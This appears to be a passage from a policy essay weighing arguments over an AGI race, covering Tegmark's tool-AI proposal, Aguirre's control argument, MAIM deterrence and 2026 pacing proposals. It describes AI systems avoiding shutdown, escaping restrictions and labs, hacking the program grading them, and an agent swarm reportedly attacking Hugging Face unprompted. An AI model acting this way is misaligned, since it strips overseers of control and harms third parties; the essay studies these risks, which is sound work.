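Tegmark cites forecasts that put AGI only a few years away, and acknowledges that some experts expect it much later. He says the date is irrelevant, because his argument depends only on whether AGI arrives before people know how to control it. This makes the argument harder to dismiss than most warnings about AI, since someone who thinks AGI is thirty years away still has to explain why people will know how to control it by then.

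To support his claim about the order of events, Tegmark describes two ways to make AGI safe and argues that neither is close to ready. One is to control something much smarter than its makers, perhaps through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The other is to "align" it by giving it goals that match humanity's interests and that it will keep as it improves itself. He complains that companies use "alignment" for something much smaller, training language models not to say harmful things, and compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that connects a language model to long-term memory, databases and other software. He thought research on controlling such hybrids was too primitive to count as a field.

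Much of this rests on his own judgement. His research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, and from that experience he considers it highly unlikely that anyone will find a solution in time, though other informed people disagree.

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. He added that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because even a company that lost the race would rather see its rivals control their AGI than see machines take over. Two commenters on the essay answered the challenge. One, who writes as Noosphere89, proposed training the system on large artificial datasets of human values before it became clever enough to trick its evaluators. The other proposed building an agent around a language model, repeatedly reminding it of its instructions, and making it check any major action against a written code of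 ethics. He said he had avoided publicising his approach because he couldn't explain how to align such agents without explaining how to build them, which is an honest reason for secrecy that Tegmark's accusation overlooked.

Tegmark told Noosphere89 that the plan contained no proofs and no numerical limits on risk, which regulators demand even for aircraft. Noosphere89 thought proofs about AGI were neither feasible nor necessary, and preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards. Another commenter doubted the comparison with aircraft, because engineers can measure the tolerances of a jet engine, whereas a reliability score for an AI would be like an honesty score for one's uncle. If that is right, Tegmark is asking for evidence that nobody could supply for any capable AI, however safe.

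Aschenbrenner is harder for Tegmark to answer than someone who dismisses the danger, because he accepts that the problem is unsolved and hopes to use a lead of up to two years to solve it. Tegmark thinks humanity may have to wait "another couple of decades". Much of their disagreement is about how long the problem will take to solve, and neither has a reliable way to estimate that.

### Tegmark's answer to the commission

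The day after the commission published its recommendation, Tegmark (2024) repeated the argument in a few paragraphs in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. He was less careful than he had been in October.

He accused the commissioners of "committing scientific fraud by suggesting AGI is almost certainly controllable". They wrote nothing about controlling AGI. Scientific fraud normally means inventing or falsifying results, and they presented none on control. They did recommend that the government acquire AGI without asking whether it could control the system, which is negligent but not fraudulent. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the fairer complaint that the report contains "surprisingly little justification" for its main recommendation.

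Tegmark also wrote that the world's leading AI experts agree that there is no way to predict or control such a system, and no reliable way to align it. This is close to right about what people can do today, and even Aschenbrenner would accept most of it. But an AGI programme would take years, so to show that it would be suicidal, Tegmark needs experts to agree that nobody will find a method in time, and they don't. The heads of the leading AI companies are betting that someone will. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the fear of a takeover is misplaced, while Hinton and Bengio take it very seriously.

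As evidence for the consensus, Tegmark pointed to 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined top researchers "to warn that AGI could cause human extinction". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence warning in May of that year. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

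Tegmark is right about who signed and that they considered extinction a real possibility. But they wrote about "AI" without mentioning AGI, and they didn't say how large the risk was, whether anyone could control AGI, or whether companies should stop building it. Three of them ran companies that were trying to build AGI and kept trying after they signed. Their statement is good evidence that the commission should have discussed the danger, but poor evidence that the race is unwinnable, because some of the signatories thought it was winnable.

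Tegmark also wrote that a system better than people at general problem solving would "by definition" be better at AI research, and could therefore improve and copy itself "at a terrifying rate". The second part is less certain than it sounds, because the rate of improvement also depends on how many chips the system has and how long its experiments take. Aschenbrenner relies on the same rapid self-improvement to argue that a lead would be decisive, so anyone who doubts it should give both arguments less weight.

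### Why Aguirre thinks AGI would absorb power

Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. In its *Acknowledgements* he describes the essay as his own opinion, compatible with FLI's official position but separate from it. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and uses the term only for systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. This is stricter than the usual definition, which a system could meet by matching humans at every cognitive task, even if it acted only when told to.

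He thinks every company and government in the race believes that intelligence is power and that it is the best one to hold that power. He also accuses companies of using the rivalry with China to fend off regulation. His example is Meta, which argued that America must secure its technological lead and that Meta should help by openly releasing its most powerful models. Releasing them openly would also give them to America's rivals.

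Aguirre argues that the race can end in only four ways: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Supporters of the commission's programme hope for the second. But Aguirre says obedient AGI wouldn't be enough to win, because the other side would soon have its own. The winner would also have to prevent its rivals from building it. A nuclear-armed government that saw this coming would try to steal or destroy the system. It might begin by sabotaging training runs or chip factories, but he doubts the attacks would stop there.

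Tegmark's argument that the race could lead to war would still apply if the control problem were solved, because other governments would see a rival's controlled AGI as a threat to themselves, just as they would see an uncontrolled one as a threat to everyone. However, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than his term "suicide race," which implies that both sides are certain to lose. Even if the risk of war is high, a leader might win too quickly for anyone to respond, or offer its rivals terms they preferred to war.

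Aguirre gives his fullest argument about control in a later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025). He says people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can do five things:

- understand what it is doing
- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

He distinguishes this from alignment. An aligned system would pursue what is good for people, but it might still refuse an order. A government racing for military advantage wants a system that obeys it, so even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence wouldn't give that government what it raced for.

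Aguirre gives three arguments that people couldn't have this kind of control over a superintelligence. The first is that it would come into conflict with the people trying to control it. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and escape restrictions, because these help it reach the goal. Anyone trying to restrain it would face an opponent that was faster and better at strategy, and Aguirre expects people to lose that contest, whatever restrictions they started with.

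Aguirre then argues that even if alignment worked perfectly and there were no conflict, people would still be too slow and too simple to direct the system. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells his main illustration, a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth the speed of her own company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Even loyal staff can't wait for her, so they find well-meaning ways to work around her, until she is in charge only on paper. *Keep the Future Human* compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Writing "do what the fern wants" into the company's bylaws would make no difference.

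Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI. A general who waits to understand every recommendation will lose to one who lets the AI decide, and a business that insists on human approval will lose customers to one that doesn't. Each handover makes sense by itself, but eventually people only click "yes, go ahead". The systems may also copy themselves beyond anyone's reach. An enforced agreement could relieve much of the competitive pressure, but it would not reduce the speed difference between humans and AI unless it also limited how fast the systems could run. Aguirre proposes such limits, built into the chips.

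He concludes that AI gives people power while it is a tool, but takes power from them as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. The first country to build superintelligence would therefore control it briefly, if at all, and the race would only determine which country released it.

The argument about speed and complexity is the most original of these, and Aguirre supports it with a theorem, Ashby's law of requisite variety. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of control theory, studied regulators meant to keep a system steady against disturbances. In the simplest case, a regulator that has R possible responses and faces D possible disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 1,000 disturbances and ten responses, at least 100 outcomes remain.

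The law shows that a slow controller with few options can't steer a complex system in detail, but it doesn't rule out coarse control. The 100 remaining outcomes might all be acceptable, and an emergency shutdown needs only one switch. To show that the switch wouldn't work, Aguirre has to return to his argument from conflict and say the superintelligence would stop anyone from reaching it. He writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but adds in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

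He also argues against the companies' favourite plan of having each generation of AI align the next. He imagines the fern charming a six-year-old into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a seven-year-old, who writes some for an eight-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step might appear to work, but whether the company looks after the fern will still depend on how much its head happens to care about ferns.

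Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the example of the slow chief executive "quite persuasive" and thought that arguments like Aguirre's were getting harder to rebut. Problems that used to be theoretical, such as reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in the way its trainers score it), had turned up in AI products that people were using. Clark's agreement carries some weight because it goes against the interests of his employer, one of the companies in the race. But the predictions that came true were about how AI systems would misbehave, and engineers may yet learn to prevent that.

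Aguirre makes two concessions that matter for the race. The commission wanted AGI, while his arguments about control mainly concern superintelligence. He connects the two by saying that AGI would soon improve itself into superintelligence. Yet he allows that roughly human-level AGI might be manageable, and that people could still prevent the next step, especially if a few parties held the AGI and felt no pressure to race each other. This is rather like Aschenbrenner's single government project with a comfortable lead. Aguirre also grants that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers used formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities very gradually. Companies would have to reverse almost entirely how they work now. Aguirre's case is therefore partly about timing too, although this gradual approach would need far more time than any lead is likely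 to provide.

### Tool AI under national safety standards

Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI and hold off on building AGI until someone can control it. He expects tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cleaner energy. He counts today's military AI as a tool too, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

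He would regulate AI much as governments regulate drugs and aircraft. A company would have to show that its product met a national safety standard before selling it, with rules ranging from light for harmless products to strict for dangerous ones. The standard for AGI would be numerical, and he gives as examples the failure rate of jet engines, below 0.0001 per cent an hour, and the risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor, below 0.0001 per cent a year. No company could release AGI at present, because nobody can currently calculate such a figure for it. He would apply the standard to development as well, as governments do with research that could start a pandemic. Companies would have a reason to work on controlling AGI, because one that succeeded could make a great deal of money from it.

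Tegmark says the United States and China don't need a treaty before each bans uncontrollable AGI. The United States didn't introduce drug safety rules as a favour to China, and it wouldn't ban uncontrollable AGI as a favour either. He argues that the American government or the Chinese Communist Party would be allowing its own overthrow if it let a company build such a system. Once each had stopped its own companies for its own sake, the two would have a shared interest in making everyone else stop. When a commenter called Akash asked whether he would support the entente strategy if China clearly refused to cooperate, Tegmark answered that this was the wrong way to look at it, because neither country's restraint depended on an agreement.

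The argument's weakness is that governments act on what they believe about AGI. A government convinced that AGI would destroy it doesn't need a treaty to stop, but several commenters pointed out that one that puts the chance of disaster at, say, one in five may prefer to take that chance if it expects its rival to take over otherwise. One of them added that a country could impose strict standards on consumer products while its armed forces secretly worked on AGI. Its rival would then need inspections, which require an agreement.

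Tegmark thinks governments haven't acted because their leaders don't yet understand what is at stake, which he blames on a disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and leaded petrol. He may be right, but if so, almost no evidence could count against his prediction. Two years later, Trump had heard the warnings from the heads of the companies themselves and had called them a hoax. This could mean that Trump still doesn't understand, or that Tegmark was wrong about how governments see their interests.

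Aguirre is less optimistic about countries acting alone. He expects people to object to any proposal to stop by saying that the other side will rush ahead, which he thinks makes it very hard for anyone to stop unilaterally. He thinks China and the United States would each have to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons, and he wants them to then sign an agreement with strong verification. His precedent is the end of the Cold War, when the two superpowers accepted that neither could win a nuclear war and began to reduce their arsenals. But they kept thousands of warheads, so the precedent supports limiting a weapon better than it supports giving one up altogether.

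The essay's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, lists his four measures. Governments would track large amounts of computing power and put hard caps on how much anyone could use for AI. They would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and set stricter safety standards for riskier systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, endorses the essay there, saying that creating AGI is suicidal and that people can have the benefits without it.

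The caps depend on chips, which are much easier to count than software. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of those chips. Aguirre proposes that manufacturers build controls into the hardware. Chips could report their location, block connections to chips outside an approved list, or stop working when a licence expired. They could also produce cryptographic proof of how much computing went into training a model, so each country could check on the other.

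A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* raised the main difficulty with caps before Aguirre's essay came out. Even if every large data centre stopped work, researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. The commenter expected small private data centres to be capable of AGI in about ten years, and home computers after that. Governments would have to watch smaller and smaller machines, and eventually confiscate some of them. A cap could delay AGI for years, but it would have to keep falling to stay effective, and each reduction would require more intrusive inspections. A ten-year delay would still be much longer than anything Aschenbrenner hopes to gain from a lead.

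### Tyranny against loss of control

Noosphere89 thought the real disagreement with Amodei was over which disaster is more likely. He noted that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who thought authoritarian rule was that likely could reasonably want to race.

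Tegmark answered that even someone who feared tyranny far more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He expected both countries to build increasingly powerful tools instead of AGI, and to keep deterring each other as they do now.

Another commenter wrote out the relationship between the two fears:

P(permanent tyranny) = P(tyranny, if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

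Suppose tyranny would follow in 70 per cent of the cases in which people kept control of AGI. If they have a 20 per cent chance of keeping control, the chance of tyranny is 14 per cent and the chance of losing control is 80 per cent. If they have a 90 per cent chance, the chance of tyranny rises to 63 per cent and the chance of losing control falls to 10 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about the risk of tyranny if people keep control and still disagree about the race, because they disagree about how likely people are to keep it. Tegmark's answer works for people who think control is unlikely, but it does little for someone who thinks China could probably build AGI that obeys the party.

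The formula also leaves out who builds the AGI. Some commenters doubted that the United States would remain a democracy if its president or armed forces alone controlled such a system. If they are right, an American victory might not prevent tyranny either.

### Building AGI in order to test it

Someone might accept that nobody should release an uncontrolled AGI and still want to build one first. As one commenter described this view, a team could create AGI in a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it was, and use the results to decide what treaties to ask for. Stronger warnings about AGI would make such a team more eager to study it before their enemies had it, unless someone persuaded them that it would escape from the laboratory.

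This is a serious problem for FLI, since its warnings could speed up the race they are meant to stop. Tegmark didn't respond to the objection, but another commenter thought it reckless to wait and see with something so important. The person who had raised the objection shared that worry. He thought laboratories were improving their security too slowly, and that a system might become able to escape soon after it became able to improve itself, with no clear warning in between. Aguirre adds that a government that has paid for a powerful system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that spies may steal it. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are another reason not to trust laboratories to contain their systems, though the systems responsible were much less capable than those FLI fears.

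### Whether tools stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the classic argument against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that competition will turn tools into agents, because a system that can act for itself is more valuable than one that waits for a person, and learns better by choosing what to try next. A commenter named Gordon raised this literature with Tegmark, saying he had agreed with Tegmark's essay until it reached tool AI.

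Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as AI that people can control, so companies would have to guarantee control for a system to qualify. Gordon objected that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include a fully independent agent if somebody could control it. Gordon thought the strategy then amounted to saying "build AI safely".

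He is right about the definition. It makes "we should build only tool AI" impossible to oppose and leaves open which systems the rules would allow. Aguirre's definition is better because it excludes systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, which an inspector could at least begin to test for. But it also exposes his plan more directly to Branwen's objection, because the plan has to hold back the product companies most want to sell. Aguirre himself reports that they are turning their resources to building autonomous agents.

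Another commenter, Tamsin, pointed out that a perfectly controllable tool could help someone build an uncontrollable system: "A benign superassistant is one query away from outputting world-ending code." Tegmark agreed that sensible standards would ban completely unrestricted assistants and permit more limited ones. He was then judging systems both by whether people can control them and by what people might do with them, a standard that would rule out many more products.

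### Tool AI against a rival's AGI

Tegmark claims that AGI wouldn't add much at present to what tools can deliver. A commenter, Bogdan, replied that tool AI didn't look competitive in the long run, and perhaps not even at the time. He asked how Tegmark would classify o1-preview, which OpenAI had released the month before, and whether the West should abandon that whole line of research, since nobody could give confident numerical guarantees about the model. Tegmark answered other parts of the comment but not the part about o1-preview.

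Tegmark's argument partly addresses the risk that China builds AGI while the United States builds only tools. An AGI that China couldn't control wouldn't work for China, so American tools wouldn't have to match it. But if China could control its AGI, a United States with only tools would probably lose any contest between them. Tegmark's plan is safe for America if controlled AGI is a long way off, or if both countries stop. He has an argument for each, but no plan for the case in which China continues and builds an AGI it can control.

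### FLI's later statements

FLI's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence drew signatures from people who agree on little else, among them Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The signatories didn't mention China or a race in the statement, and included national security only in a list of worries.

A year earlier, Tegmark had proposed holding back AGI. The signatories wanted to prohibit superintelligence, which would in principle still allow AI at around human level. Tegmark would have lifted his ban in return for a numerical guarantee of safety, but the signatories would keep theirs if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if it were proven safe.

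By September 2026 world leaders were using some of FLI's language. On 24 September FLI welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but said the situation was urgent and needed practical solutions. Four days later Mark Brakel, its director of policy, responded to a joint statement by heads of state, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. FLI published his response with a call for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. In Aguirre's account, this step would take AGI to superintelligence. On 5 November Michael Kleinman, who runs FLI's US policy work, greeted the Senate election results by claiming that "the pro-human movement is winning".

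FLI still believes that people are closer to building these systems than to controlling them, but its political expectations have changed. In 2024 Tegmark thought governments would stop AGI for their own sake once they understood it, and that agreements would follow. By late 2026 FLI was asking heads of state to put pressure on companies and looking to American elections for support. It had also narrowed its most urgent demand to a single practice, which a government could restrict without first deciding what counts as AGI. Companies would find it harder to object that the terms of this demand are unclear. The United States would still have to decide what to do if China won't accept the same limit, a problem Akash raised in 2024.

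## Other objections to an AGI Manhattan Project

Someone can believe that people will learn to control AGI and still oppose a crash programme to build it. The programme might provoke a war, for example, or give one government too much power over its own citizens. People who object on these grounds agree with FLI that the commission's plan was a mistake, but often disagree about whether anyone should build AGI at all, whether keeping chips from China helps, and whether threats can replace an agreement.

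### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if the United States started an AGI Manhattan Project, China would probably try to disable it before it finished. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 warning about extinction. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that a pause would benefit China. Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data.

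Their argument applies whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. If Chinese leaders learned that the United States was about to build it, they would have a reason to stop the project in either case. If the Americans lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept control, China would face a rival that could disarm it. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

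Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

The threat applies to bids for dominance, especially what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think that anyone who tried it at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control.

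A rival would first have to notice the project, but large data centres show up on satellite images, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They picture the commission's project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and leading researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The commission never proposed a compound, so their picture is closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than to the commission's recommendation.

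The rival could then escalate in stages:

1. It spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It secretly steals the model, tampers with the training data, or makes chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. It openly attacks cooling systems or power plants through their computers, or deletes code.
4. It attacks data centres or power plants physically, though the authors think this is probably unnecessary.
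5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat of sabotage should deter a government from starting an AGI Manhattan Project, because it can't protect the project and would expect to lose its investment. Burying the data centres would make them take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage them during construction.

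Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default but say governments should work to keep it stable. They want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. They also want each side to build its largest data centres far from cities and make clear what it would attack and when. Inspections would help spare data centres that only run consumer products from attack. AI systems might do the inspecting. They could read a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules.

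The United States could still compete in other ways. The authors want it to make more of its own chips, so that it depends less on Taiwan, and to admit more foreign AI scientists. They also want its armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons.

Much of the published criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before the danger arrives, based on what its spies have found. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions how well the analogy holds. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They can count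 chips, but a company might advance through a better algorithm. A government that misread the signs might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he worries that once an intelligence recursion starts, a rival might have too little time to respond, so the trigger for sabotage would need to come earlier and be easier to recognise.

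Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect intelligence or a perfectly sharp threshold, and that the alternatives are worse. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, since nuclear deterrence was never certain either.

The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* are less encouraging, though. The paper notes that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The paper also compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Mutual assured destruction began only after both superpowers had the bomb. It discouraged them from using nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM has the harder task of discouraging countries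 from building something.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. But if a government thinks a training run simply went badly, it doesn't learn that its rival will stop the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to keep their models safe from terrorists, while MAIM depends on Chinese spies being able to get in. A company's security could conceivably be strong enough to keep terrorists out and weak enough to let Chinese spies in, but that would be hard to aim for.

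The companies' behaviour since then is a partial test of the claim that MAIM is the default. In 2025 the authors wrote that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way. The threat of sabotage hasn't persuaded the companies to stop, and by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had started to speed up its own development across the industry. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged an American training run, though any sabotage may be secret, or Chinese leaders may not think the danger is close.

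Like Aguirre, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nuclear-armed government to attack a rival's superintelligence project, but they have much less faith in a moratorium. They argue that armies want the same hazardous capabilities that are supposed to trigger one, and that countries will break any treaty that has neither verification nor a threat of force behind it. But they would use the threat of force to obtain inspections, and eventually off-switches that several countries control together, which would amount to a fairly strict agreement. They don't want to ban superintelligence permanently, and they expect the standoff to end eventually in a way that lets people benefit from the technology.

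They support export controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, but their example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that diverts chips to China. The licences and location checks they propose would also help enforce the computing caps that Aguirre wants, as long as China accepted the same checks.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of attack will keep the peace. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, treats the same fear as a reason not to start a race. People who want to race already assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They need the first assumption because there would otherwise be little to win, and the second because it gives them more reason to expect China to race. Katzke and Futerman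 argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, even for the country in front.

The most direct danger is war. If Chinese leaders understand what superintelligence can do, they will see that an American project is about to leave them defenceless, and they may decide to fight while they still can. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report similarly warns that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might act against Taiwan, attack American interests elsewhere, or disrupt the AI work itself.

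The next danger Katzke and Futerman describe is loss of control. A system able to defeat a nuclear-armed state might well be able to defeat its makers, and a race would leave them less time to prevent it. This inference is weaker than the one about war, because military power alone doesn't make a technology uncontrollable. A hydrogen bomb is also decisive, but it has no aims of its own. To reach Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, racers would also have to believe that superintelligence will act with considerable independence. Most of them do, since they expect it to run research laboratories and armies.

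The last danger applies to a country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI. A government with enough power to overwhelm every foreign rival could also overwhelm its own courts, legislature and voters. The race could then destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution to prevent this, but he also expects AI to replace many of the soldiers and officials who could refuse illegal orders.

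*The Manhattan Trap* is hard for Aschenbrenner to dismiss because it argues from his own premises, but people who don't share them can ignore it. It gives no reason to oppose ordinary competition, since someone who wants AI mainly for economic growth and better drones doesn't assume a decisive advantage. A committed racer could also answer that if China goes ahead regardless, the United States will face most of these dangers anyway. To resist that answer, Katzke and Futerman need cooperation to be possible. They think it is, because on the same assumptions China has just as much to fear from a race.

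Their conclusion is closer to FLI's than Hendrycks and colleagues' is, since they want countries to control the development of superintelligence together. But they rely on cooperation more than Tegmark did in 2024, when he expected each government to stop out of self-interest. Their reasoning also counts against export controls meant to widen the American lead, because a wider lead gives China more reason to strike early. They could still consistently support tracking chips so that both sides can verify a deal.

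### One project or several

A crash programme would probably merge the leading companies' work, or at least put it under one authority. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising the work would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

At present, a company that misused a very capable AI would face competitors with similar systems and a government that could punish it. If the government ran the only project, it would have no competitors and would be regulating itself. A small group of officials, or a single president, could then use AI that nobody else could match. Even without a coup, the public would lose its main way of finding out what such systems could do, which is to use the products.

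Aschenbrenner's objection to leaving such power with a chief executive is strong if AI research becomes so fast that a company can turn a lead of weeks into permanent dominance. If several companies stay close together, they can continue to check one another, and merging them would remove that safeguard.

A merger would also end racing between American companies, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but the single project would still have a Chinese rival, and China might speed up in response to an announced national effort. Governments could slow the domestic race without a merger by imposing the same rules on every company, or by relaxing competition law so that companies may agree on limits. Amodei asked for help of this kind in September 2026, because companies that coordinate on their own may break the law.

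Security is the other main argument for a single project. Aschenbrenner is probably right that companies can't keep out Chinese intelligence without government help, and one site is easier to guard than five. But that site would also hold everything worth stealing. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project, censored its mail and limited what each worker knew, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos. The government could instead impose strict security on several companies, which would avoid creating one obvious target for spies or for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

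FLI shares the fear of concentrated power but would rather nobody developed AGI, while other critics of a single project may still want AGI built. Some of them would be happy for five companies to build it, which to Tegmark would mean five chances to lose control. Aguirre has a reason to prefer fewer developers, because he concedes that a few parties might manage roughly human-level AGI. The debate over centralising concerns who should run AGI development and doesn't settle what to do about chip exports or deterrence.

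### Using a lead to buy time

After Aschenbrenner's essays, some supporters of the idea that a country should get ahead in order to be careful left out the crash programme. The Institute for Progress, a Washington innovation policy think tank, took this approach in August 2026. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations.

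Their proposals concern automated AI research, the same practice that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. They would first define thresholds at which this automation becomes likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from its riskiest research. The company could use them to make further automation safer or to get existing AI into wider use. Its chips and staff would stay busy, so this should set the company back less than a complete stop would.

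Fist and colleagues aren't sure that pacing of this kind would do more good than harm, so they mostly recommend preparation. They want measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research never became dangerous. For instance, companies would publish more about how far they have automated their own work, and Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks. The government would speed up the development of verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could check compliance with an agreement. They also rule out measures that systematically disadvantage the more careful companies and countries, which would probably exclude a voluntary pause.

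By late 2026 FLI was also focusing on AI that builds better AI. FLI wanted immediate limits, while Fist and colleagues wanted the government to be ready to impose limits it might never need. They think the lead over China is worth enlarging and do not object in principle to building AGI.

A month later, in September 2026, Amodei went further and called on the companies to slow down. In 2024 he had wanted democracies to use their lead to gain military superiority and bargain from strength. The Decoder reported that as late as June 2026 he was still describing cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies behind export controls. He gave two reasons for slowing down.

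In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026 because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also pointed to an incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

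He still thought that FLI's 2023 pause would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have used the time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 showed real deception and cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. FLI could reply that governments needed the time too, and that a pause in 2023 would have given them three more years to learn how to slow AI down.

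Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which he committed Anthropic to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei was therefore willing to negotiate with China before winning the race, which he hadn't proposed in 2024.

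### How much time a lead can buy

He attached a condition. As Bauschard reports, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. This is true if China keeps going at its usual speed. If slower American progress also slows China, the lead buys more time than that. Let L be the lead, s the speed of American companies as a fraction of normal, and c the speed of Chinese companies, also as a fraction of normal. As long as c is larger than s, the delay that the Americans can afford before China draws level is:

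delay = L × (1 − s) / (c − s)

Suppose the lead is six months and the Americans work at half speed. If China continues at full speed, c is 1 and the delay equals the lead. China catches up after a year, by which time the Americans are six months behind where they would have been. If China slows to three-quarters of its normal speed, it catches up after two years, and the delay grows to a year.

One argument for domestic limits in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is that China would probably slow down too, because its companies copy American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. On this analysis, limits on American computing power or on automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of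 it. Companies might lose even less of the lead by holding new models back for longer before release, though that wouldn't slow the development of dangerous capabilities inside the companies.

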